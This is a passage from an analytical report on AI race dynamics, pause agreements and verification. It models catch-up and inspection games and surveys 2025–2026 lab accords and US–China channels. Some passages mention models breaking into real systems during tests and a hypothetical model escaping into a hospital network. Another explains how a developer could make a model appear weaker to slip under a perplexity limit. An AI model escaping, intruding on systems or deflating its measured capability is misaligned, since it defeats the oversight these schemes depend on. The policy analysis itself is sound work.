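The first term, *a*, is the follower's own research, which speeds up as the follower gets more compute and better models. The second is diffusion, which closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month and ends if the follower takes the lead.

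If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less left to copy. Treating *a* as constant for simplicity, a follower that starts with a gap of *G* catches up after

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

months. Suppose the leader is 12 points ahead on some index when it stops and the follower is gaining two points a month, which makes its lag six months. About 0.4 points of the monthly gain come from its own research, and the rest comes from diffusion, which closes 13.3 per cent of the gap each month.

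| Months after the leader stops | Gap (points) | Follower's monthly gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.4 |

The follower narrows the gap by nearly five points in the first three months and by only one and a half in the last three. A six-month lag therefore gives the leader a year before the follower catches up.

The six and twelve months are both judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan used them to calculate how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion. The result is 81 per cent in the full model, where research speeds up over time, and 80 per cent in the simple version. In the simple version, a lag of four months would raise the share to 94 per cent, and a lag of eight would lower it to 58 per cent. The 81 per cent therefore depends on two judgements, and nobody has measured it.

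By the same equation, secrecy that halves diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and chip controls that cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthen it to 13.5 months. Both help, but neither gives the leader much extra time, and Gan does not count what they would cost.

A leader could use the time to pause and do safety research. In the model, the probability of a catastrophe in either country is 80 per cent if both race, and 29 per cent if the leader pauses in this way for 12 months. Other ways of slowing down can increase the danger. A monthly limit on risk reduces the leader's own danger from 75 to 65 per cent when it has no foreign rival, but raises the global danger from 80 to 97 per cent when the follower is racing. The limit slows the leader mainly at the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to reach the same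 stage with less safety knowledge.

### Why time runs out during a pause

Two countries that pause together can pause for longer, since neither is catching up with the other. In the same model, a joint pause of 24 months reduces the danger to 7 per cent, and a pause of 36 months reduces it to 2.3 per cent.

However, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the later the follower breaks the agreement and starts research in secret, the more compute it has. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the beginning, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The capability gap is the same in each case, so a government that watched only the gap would not notice that it had less time to respond.

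Gan uses a simple game to work out how long an agreement could last. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. If it cheats and the other finds out too late, it gets 3.2. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own research and both get 1. A chance *q* of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating if

1 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*) ≤ 2.5

so *q* has to be at least 32 per cent. As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work more intensively to keep the same chance of discovery. Each country gains only 1.5 from the agreement, so it will not pay more than that for inspections. At the assumed cost, inspectors need 6.9 months to have a 32 per cent chance, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that after month 18.9.

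Changing one term at a time gives these results for a planned pause of 36 months:

| Terms | Last month at which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | The agreement never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart research after discovering cheating | 10.9 |
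| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the agreement more valuable. Gan assumes that it cuts the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises each country's payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting and inspections more worthwhile. The model's limit is 31.8, after which the pause is due to end before a cheat could catch up.

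A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much inspection and cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement. An agreement with a 32 per cent chance of discovery could restrain a government that weighs costs and benefits as the model assumes, but it gives little protection against one that is desperate or badly informed.

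The results also depend on how the follower keeps up. A follower that is six months behind and keeps pace entirely through its own research would need six months to catch up once the pause began. Inspectors need 6.9 months, so no agreement is possible at the assumed cost. A follower that relies on copying is easier to hold to an agreement, because it has little to copy once the leader stops. Secrecy could therefore make a later pause harder to agree on if it led a country to build up its own research instead of copying.

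### Which assumptions matter and which could be measured

Gan invented the values for winning, surviving and losing, and the dates depend heavily on them. The risk from a race is 40 per cent in the game but 80 per cent in the takeoff model. At 80 per cent, a country that discovered cheating would at first rather wait than race, so its threat to restart would not deter anybody. The agreement could then work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario with a 28 per cent risk, cooperation is worth less and the agreement fails almost immediately.

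Cheating also has to bring a lasting benefit. In the takeoff model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes the takeoff first after the pause ends. The follower therefore gains only if it can use its temporary lead for something decisive, such as a military advantage. No test on today's models could settle whether the follower could use its lead that way.

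Much of the benefit of a joint pause depends on what happens after the first country finishes the takeoff. Gan assumes that this country then also removes the danger from the other country's AI. If the other country instead finishes its own takeoff with its weaker safety research, the danger after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent rather than 7 per cent.

All of Gan's results also depend on safety research making later systems safer. If the research achieved nothing, a delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down. Researchers can measure how quickly they correct known faults in today's models, but this is weak evidence about faults that may appear only in much stronger ones. The probability of catastrophe is just as hard to measure. If it is below about 12 per cent at full speed, impatience and disregard for the shared danger would be enough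 to push the laboratories faster than the assumed pace, so the commercial prize is no longer needed to explain that pace.

Other inputs are easier to check. Analysts can use chip sales and electricity consumption to estimate how fast compute is growing. Governments could test inspectors by asking one team to hide a training run and another to find it. Companies' records would show how long they keep new models in-house before release. Sales after each major release would show how much business a company gains by being first, but not how much military advantage a lead gives.

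The share of a follower's progress that comes from diffusion may be the most useful of these to measure, because it can determine whether an agreement is possible. Observing followers after leaders stop publishing research and selling access would be a better test than past test scores, which cannot show this share. If the leading laboratories withheld several models in a row, a follower that depended on them should slow down within months, while one with strong research of its own should continue at nearly the same speed.

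## Agreements among laboratories and between states, 2025–2026

In the models of 2026, a pause works only if each side agrees to stop and can see that the other has stopped. The agreements that laboratories and governments had reached by December 2026 cover joint testing, audits and warnings of accidents, but none limits how fast anyone develops AI. More ambitious schemes are still proposals.

### Tests that governments share

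After a summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced AI. In April 2024 they agreed to develop tests together, and by the end of that year they had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In November 2024 they and eight other members, including Japan, Singapore and the European Union, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China did not join.

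In the network's first exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. This also makes the lag between American and Chinese models hard to measure, and it would matter even more if a treaty limited capabilities and two governments scored the same model differently.

The institutes share methods and results but not model weights. A follower learns how to measure a dangerous skill, which might help it train a model to have that skill, but it learns little else about building models. Practising on an open-weight model also avoids having to decide whom to trust with a private one. In July 2026, the British and American institutes needed no agreement with China to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model, because Moonshot had put it on sale, but they could not have tested a withheld model this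 way.

### Safety work that rivals can do together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, considers how much a government risks by working with a rival on safety. Joint research could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than it helps the government. It could also expose sensitive information or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a flaw in software that both sides will use.

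Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research on these risks: verification, common protocols, shared infrastructure and the evaluation of models. They conclude that verification and protocols may be suitable for cooperation. A protocol might be a standard form for reporting accidents, from which a rival would learn almost nothing about how to train a model. Cooperating on evaluation is riskier because, as described earlier, tests of dangerous skills can also help a developer train models in those skills.

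Verification also suits joint research because rivals would have to do much of the work together anyway. Neither would trust a monitoring device that the other had designed alone. The research would not restrict either side, but it could produce the tools that a later agreement would need. Those tools may take years to develop, so it would be a mistake to wait for an agreement before starting.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

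In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share China's experience and products, especially with developing countries. Days earlier, the American government had published its AI Action Plan, which called for the United States to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

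President Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards at the same Shanghai conference a year later, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

China's offer resembles Atoms for Peace, but it is mainly about access and common rules, whereas that programme led to inspections and eventually to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The offer also differs from the kind of technology-sharing bargain Stafford and Trager modelled, because the recipient countries were not about to build a dangerous system and are not giving one up. They would gain cheaper technology and some say over standards, while China would gain users and a forum in which the United States has less influence.

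None of this slows the two countries competing for the lead, but it could matter later, because a limit that only two states accept would be easier to evade from a third.

### Employees ask for brakes

The pressure to limit speed came largely from inside the American companies. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that countries could use to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do AI research themselves.

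The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Building that ability first makes sense if restraint depends on verification, though the limited request also made the letter easier to sign. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for an actual slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call.

### The White House accord

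On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other computer systems.
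2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The wording about break-ins followed several cases in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached real systems during tests.

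The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The article also notes that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers or had promised to. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

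Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that lead companies to take risks that the public bears.

Pascal's last point matches Gan's objection that the accord does not limit the speed of development. The accord also sets no penalties. Audits could reduce the danger at a given speed, but they could also help companies go faster if customers and officials come to regard audited companies as safe.

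Some evidence suggests that companies will hold back without a rule. The day before the signing, OpenAI stopped the release of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". But one laboratory's restraint achieves little in Gan's model, and the accord gives OpenAI no assurance that its competitors will also hold back.

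The arrangement discloses very little outside the company, since most of the findings go to the company's own board, so it does little to reassure anyone else. Chinese developers do not take part, and a competitor cannot tell from a favourable audit whether a company has slowed down.

### Amodei's November plan

Amodei proposed stronger measures in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law requiring frontier companies to assess their risks and submit to outside tests, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

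The wait would have more effect as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose a company needs nine months to develop each generation of models. A three-month wait could lengthen the cycle to a year and cut the company's speed to three quarters of what it was. If automated research shortened development to one month, the same wait could lengthen the cycle to four months and cut the speed to a quarter. The real effect would be smaller in both cases because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. Still, a fixed wait would limit the acceleration that worries Amodei most, and nobody would have to agree in advance on how fast is too fast.

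It also limits what companies do in private. Customers would see a new model on the usual date and could not tell whether the company had already been using it for research for weeks. That is a good reason to have evaluators on site to look for hidden progress, which makes pacing hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Because the evaluators would also see the company's most valuable methods, a government would have to vet them and restrict where they could work next, much as RAND recommends for a laboratory's own staff.

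An American law would not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot. A foreign follower would gain on the leader during each wait, although the leader would still make some progress. If the follower is six months behind and needs a year to catch up with a leader that stops completely, as in Gan's example, the leader could wait 90 days once and stay ahead. Several waits in a row could use up most of its lead unless the follower also slowed down.

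### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

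If a text has *N* words and the model gave the *i*th word a probability *pᵢ* before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*)

A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. The measure is attractive for an agreement because it gives a single number, nobody has to write thousands of exam questions, and a rival learns little about a model's design from it.

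On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A developer near the limit could make its model appear worse by adding a step that makes it less confident. If that step lowered the probability the model gives each correct word from 50 to 40 per cent, perplexity would rise from 2 to 2.5, while the model's first choice of word could stay the same.

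Kaplan also objects that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The gains since o1 have come largely from reinforcement learning.

Comparing models with people is also difficult. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, found that even small language models of the time beat people at this task. A model can therefore be far better than people at prediction but much worse at running a company or a laboratory. Perplexity, a measure of next-token prediction, might be useful alongside other measures, but a limit based on it alone would be weak.

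### Do the proposals protect incumbents?

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. The worry is reasonable, because a company with billions in revenue can afford outside tests and resident evaluators, whereas a new competitor might have to pay for them before it had any customers. Companies that already have the strongest models would also have the most influence over the standards.

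How serious this is depends on the details of the rules. Rules that applied only to models near the frontier would not affect a small developer. A compulsory wait also holds back the leader first and gives followers time to catch up, which an incumbent would not normally want. A fixed ceiling on capability might let competitors catch up too, but it would prevent any newcomer from winning customers by exceeding it.

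The companies also have a legal reason to involve the government. American competition law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, so OpenAI's proposed agreement among laboratories would probably need official approval or an exemption, even if its purpose were safety. The proposals for a common rule could be justified even if they also served the commercial interests of incumbents.

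### A channel for AI incidents

Meanwhile, talks between the US and Chinese governments were much narrower. Before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The American side proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

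The visit ended with two agreements on AI. The United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House listed both agreements in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms that the Chinese government announced the same two points.

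The texts differ in one respect. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council's version uses "AI" throughout. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The difference is minor, but it shows the risk of relying on one government's account of what both accepted.

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

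An AI equivalent would have to deal with less obvious cases. If an American company's test model escaped onto the internet and entered a Chinese hospital's network, the Chinese government would want to know quickly that it was an accident. But a useful warning would describe what the model can do, which might reveal an unreleased capability. Ding describes the same dilemma for laboratories, except that here the government receiving the warning is itself the rival. Officials could reduce the problem by agreeing to report only a short list of facts, such as which systems are affected and how to block the model, but not how it was trained.

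The channel doesn't restrain either side, and neither can check whether the other is reporting honestly. It could still keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

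American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios said it could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance". On the day of the White House accord, Trump said he had not wanted to do much with China: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" A leading country that thinks this way sees no reason to bargain with its rival until the gap narrows or an accident frightens it.

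### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year and lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days earlier the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

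Different accounts of the result soon appeared:

- **The Chinese account, 19 November.** Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account, from the state news agency Xinhua and carried by Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions no agreed guardrails.
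- **Trump at the APEC summit, 19 November.** He opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.
- **Trump in Washington, 20 November.** He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint guardrails, as the Russian state news agency reported in RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026).
- **Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, 20 November.** He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

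Trump's two statements are compatible, since a president can reject rules from an international body and still make a deal with one rival. But agreeing to work out guardrails does not settle what any of them will be, and the Chinese account does not mention even that agreement. The safest reading is that both leaders said they wanted to cooperate and that Trump later described this as a promise.

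The military understanding is more concrete but still vague. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to begin an attack. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike or merely switches the system on. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

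A better-documented precedent dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. Neither promise is easy to check. An inspector can count missiles but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a human order, and an operator could change the software in minutes. The promise may last anyway, because a government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war.

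Bessent also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He did not think the military understanding conflicted with this. Strictly, it does not, because it restricts how armed forces use AI, not how fast anyone develops it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A single shared project

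A more radical way to end a race is for the competitors to build the technology together. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed this for atomic energy in 1946. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, applies a similar idea to AI. Member states would support one highly secure organisation with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced systems, ban such work everywhere else, and share the benefits.

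Such a project would remove the reason to cut corners, since there would be nobody to beat. A follower would exchange its uncertain chance of winning for a share in the result and a vote on how to use it. The members would have to agree on how much each vote counts. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, have suggested learning from Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. Votes depended on investment, and the American share began at about 61 per cent, but on important questions the United States also needed the support of partners holding a further 12.5 per cent, so it could not decide them alone.

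The main objection is that a single project concentrates power. When several companies have comparable systems, each can expose or resist another's abuse. If one project has the only superhuman system, whoever controls it could dominate their own government as well as foreign ones. For this reason, Forethought's *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024) tentatively opposed merging Western efforts. A merger might ease competition among Western companies, but it might also alarm China into racing harder.

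Its effect on leaks is just as uncertain. One site is easier to guard than six companies, but a spy who got in could steal everything. Staff would come from many countries, each vouching for its own people. Klaus Fuchs entered Los Alamos this way, as a member of the British team. A project shared with China would make some theft unnecessary, but if it broke up, both countries would leave with the same knowledge and could start a much closer race.

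Voting rules, outside inspectors and a requirement to divide the finished system among members would reduce the danger of a takeover, but they might not hold against people with access to the most capable AI in the world. Pooling is therefore easier to justify for safety research, or for a shared data centre where inspectors test models, than for frontier systems.

### Plan A and how inspectors could count training runs

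Under Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, several developers remain in place, states declare their compute, auditors inspect the chip clusters, and developers do their research transparently. In the scenario from which Gan took the 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, the group also considered having outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government set a ceiling on it. It judged that this would lower the risk to about 40 per cent.

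Compute is the natural place to start because large data centres are hard to hide. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, shows how inspectors could go from counting chips to checking what they do:

1. Each chip occasionally records a hash of the weights it is working on.
2. The owner keeps a record of every large training run.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random, read their hashes and ask the owner to show which run produced them.
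4. They repeat small parts of that run to confirm that the record is genuine.
5. Authorities track chips from the factory, so that the owner cannot do the forbidden work on chips nobody has declared.

Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. Suppose a country declares a million and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance that they include at least one of these is

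1 − 0.99*ⁿ*

With 300 chips, this comes to 95 per cent. The difficulty is that the formula covers only declared chips with honest records.

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would draw about 14 megawatts, as much as a modest factory. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, the cluster would take nine and a half months to complete 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the old AI Diffusion Framework, which would give intelligence agencies some time to find it. But if better algorithms kept halving the compute needed every eight months, a cheat could get the same result two years later in about five weeks. CNAS's middle estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone would fill 14 such clusters. An agreement would therefore need a good count of existing chips at the start and a lower threshold every year. Even then, Gan calculates, a pause could hold for only a limited time.

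### What inspectors would learn

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the information that inspections give a rival. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but not so much that it becomes easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in cases as different as the Cold War and Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War.

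A declaration of AI compute would show an enemy which buildings to bomb or hack. An auditor who repeats part of a training run may learn the model's design, data mixture and training method. A complete audit could also expose military work.

Technology can limit what inspectors learn. A hash of a model's weights does not reveal the weights themselves. The two sides could also repeat the training run in a sealed room, on a computer that both had examined and that would output only whether the run matched the record. This protects the methods, provided that neither side has tampered with the computer. It doesn't hide the location of the data centre, and hostile states have not yet tried such a system on a frontier training run.

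Transparent research is a more drastic solution, since an auditor cannot steal a method that the developer has already published. It would also let outside scientists look for dangers, and Gan's results suggest that developers would have less reason to hurry if they shared every finding immediately. But the leader would give up its advantage in know-how. A country that broke the agreement would start with everyone's best methods, so its catch-up time might be close to zero and the other side would have little warning. States outside the agreement could also read the research.

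Under Plan A, the agreement would then depend almost entirely on controlling chips. This seems workable if the chip count is accurate but very risky if it is not. A compromise would be to publish safety research and show capability research only to inspectors, although developers would keep disputing which research belonged in which category.

China, as the follower, would have its own doubts. A freeze at present levels would make the American advantage in computing power permanent, while equal limits would require American companies to leave many of their chips idle. Stalin faced a similar choice over the Baruch plan. Plan A offers China more than Baruch offered the Soviet Union, since China would receive American research and could check that the United States had slowed down. Whether this is enough depends on how much each government fears the race.

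### The arrangements compared

In most rows of the table, the follower is China or a Chinese developer.

| Arrangement | What is shared | What is restrained | Who checks | What the follower gains | How it copes with leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-institute network | Tests and results | Nothing | Institutes compare results | Better tests, if it is a member | Can practise on public models |
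| Joint safety research by rivals | Verification tools, reporting protocols | Nothing | Each government | Tools for a later agreement | Leaves out work close to capabilities |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposal) | Products, experience, standards | No specific limit | Undecided | Cheaper technology for poorer countries, influence for China | Unclear |
| Single shared project (proposal) | The most advanced systems | Frontier work outside the project | Member states | A vote and a share of the benefits | One guarded site, but staff from many countries |
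| White House accord | Good practice among six companies | Nothing on speed | Company staff, outside auditors, boards | Very little | Findings stay mostly inside companies |
| Amodei's plan (proposal) | Test results and access for evaluators | Risky training, early use of new models in research | Government and resident evaluators | Time to catch up | Needs vetted evaluators |
| OpenAI's limits (proposal) | Capability scores | How far AI exceeds people | Undecided | Time, and a clue to the leader's progress | Scores reveal little about methods |
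| US–China incident channel | Warnings of accidents | Nothing | Nobody | Earlier notice of danger | Could limit warnings to a few agreed facts |
| Shenzhen military understanding | Nothing | Autonomous "major" military action | Nobody | The same restraint on its rival | No secrets change hands |
| Plan A (proposal) | Compute declarations and research | Large-scale development | Auditors at the clusters | The leader's research, and evidence that it has slowed | Publishes methods, relies on control of chips |
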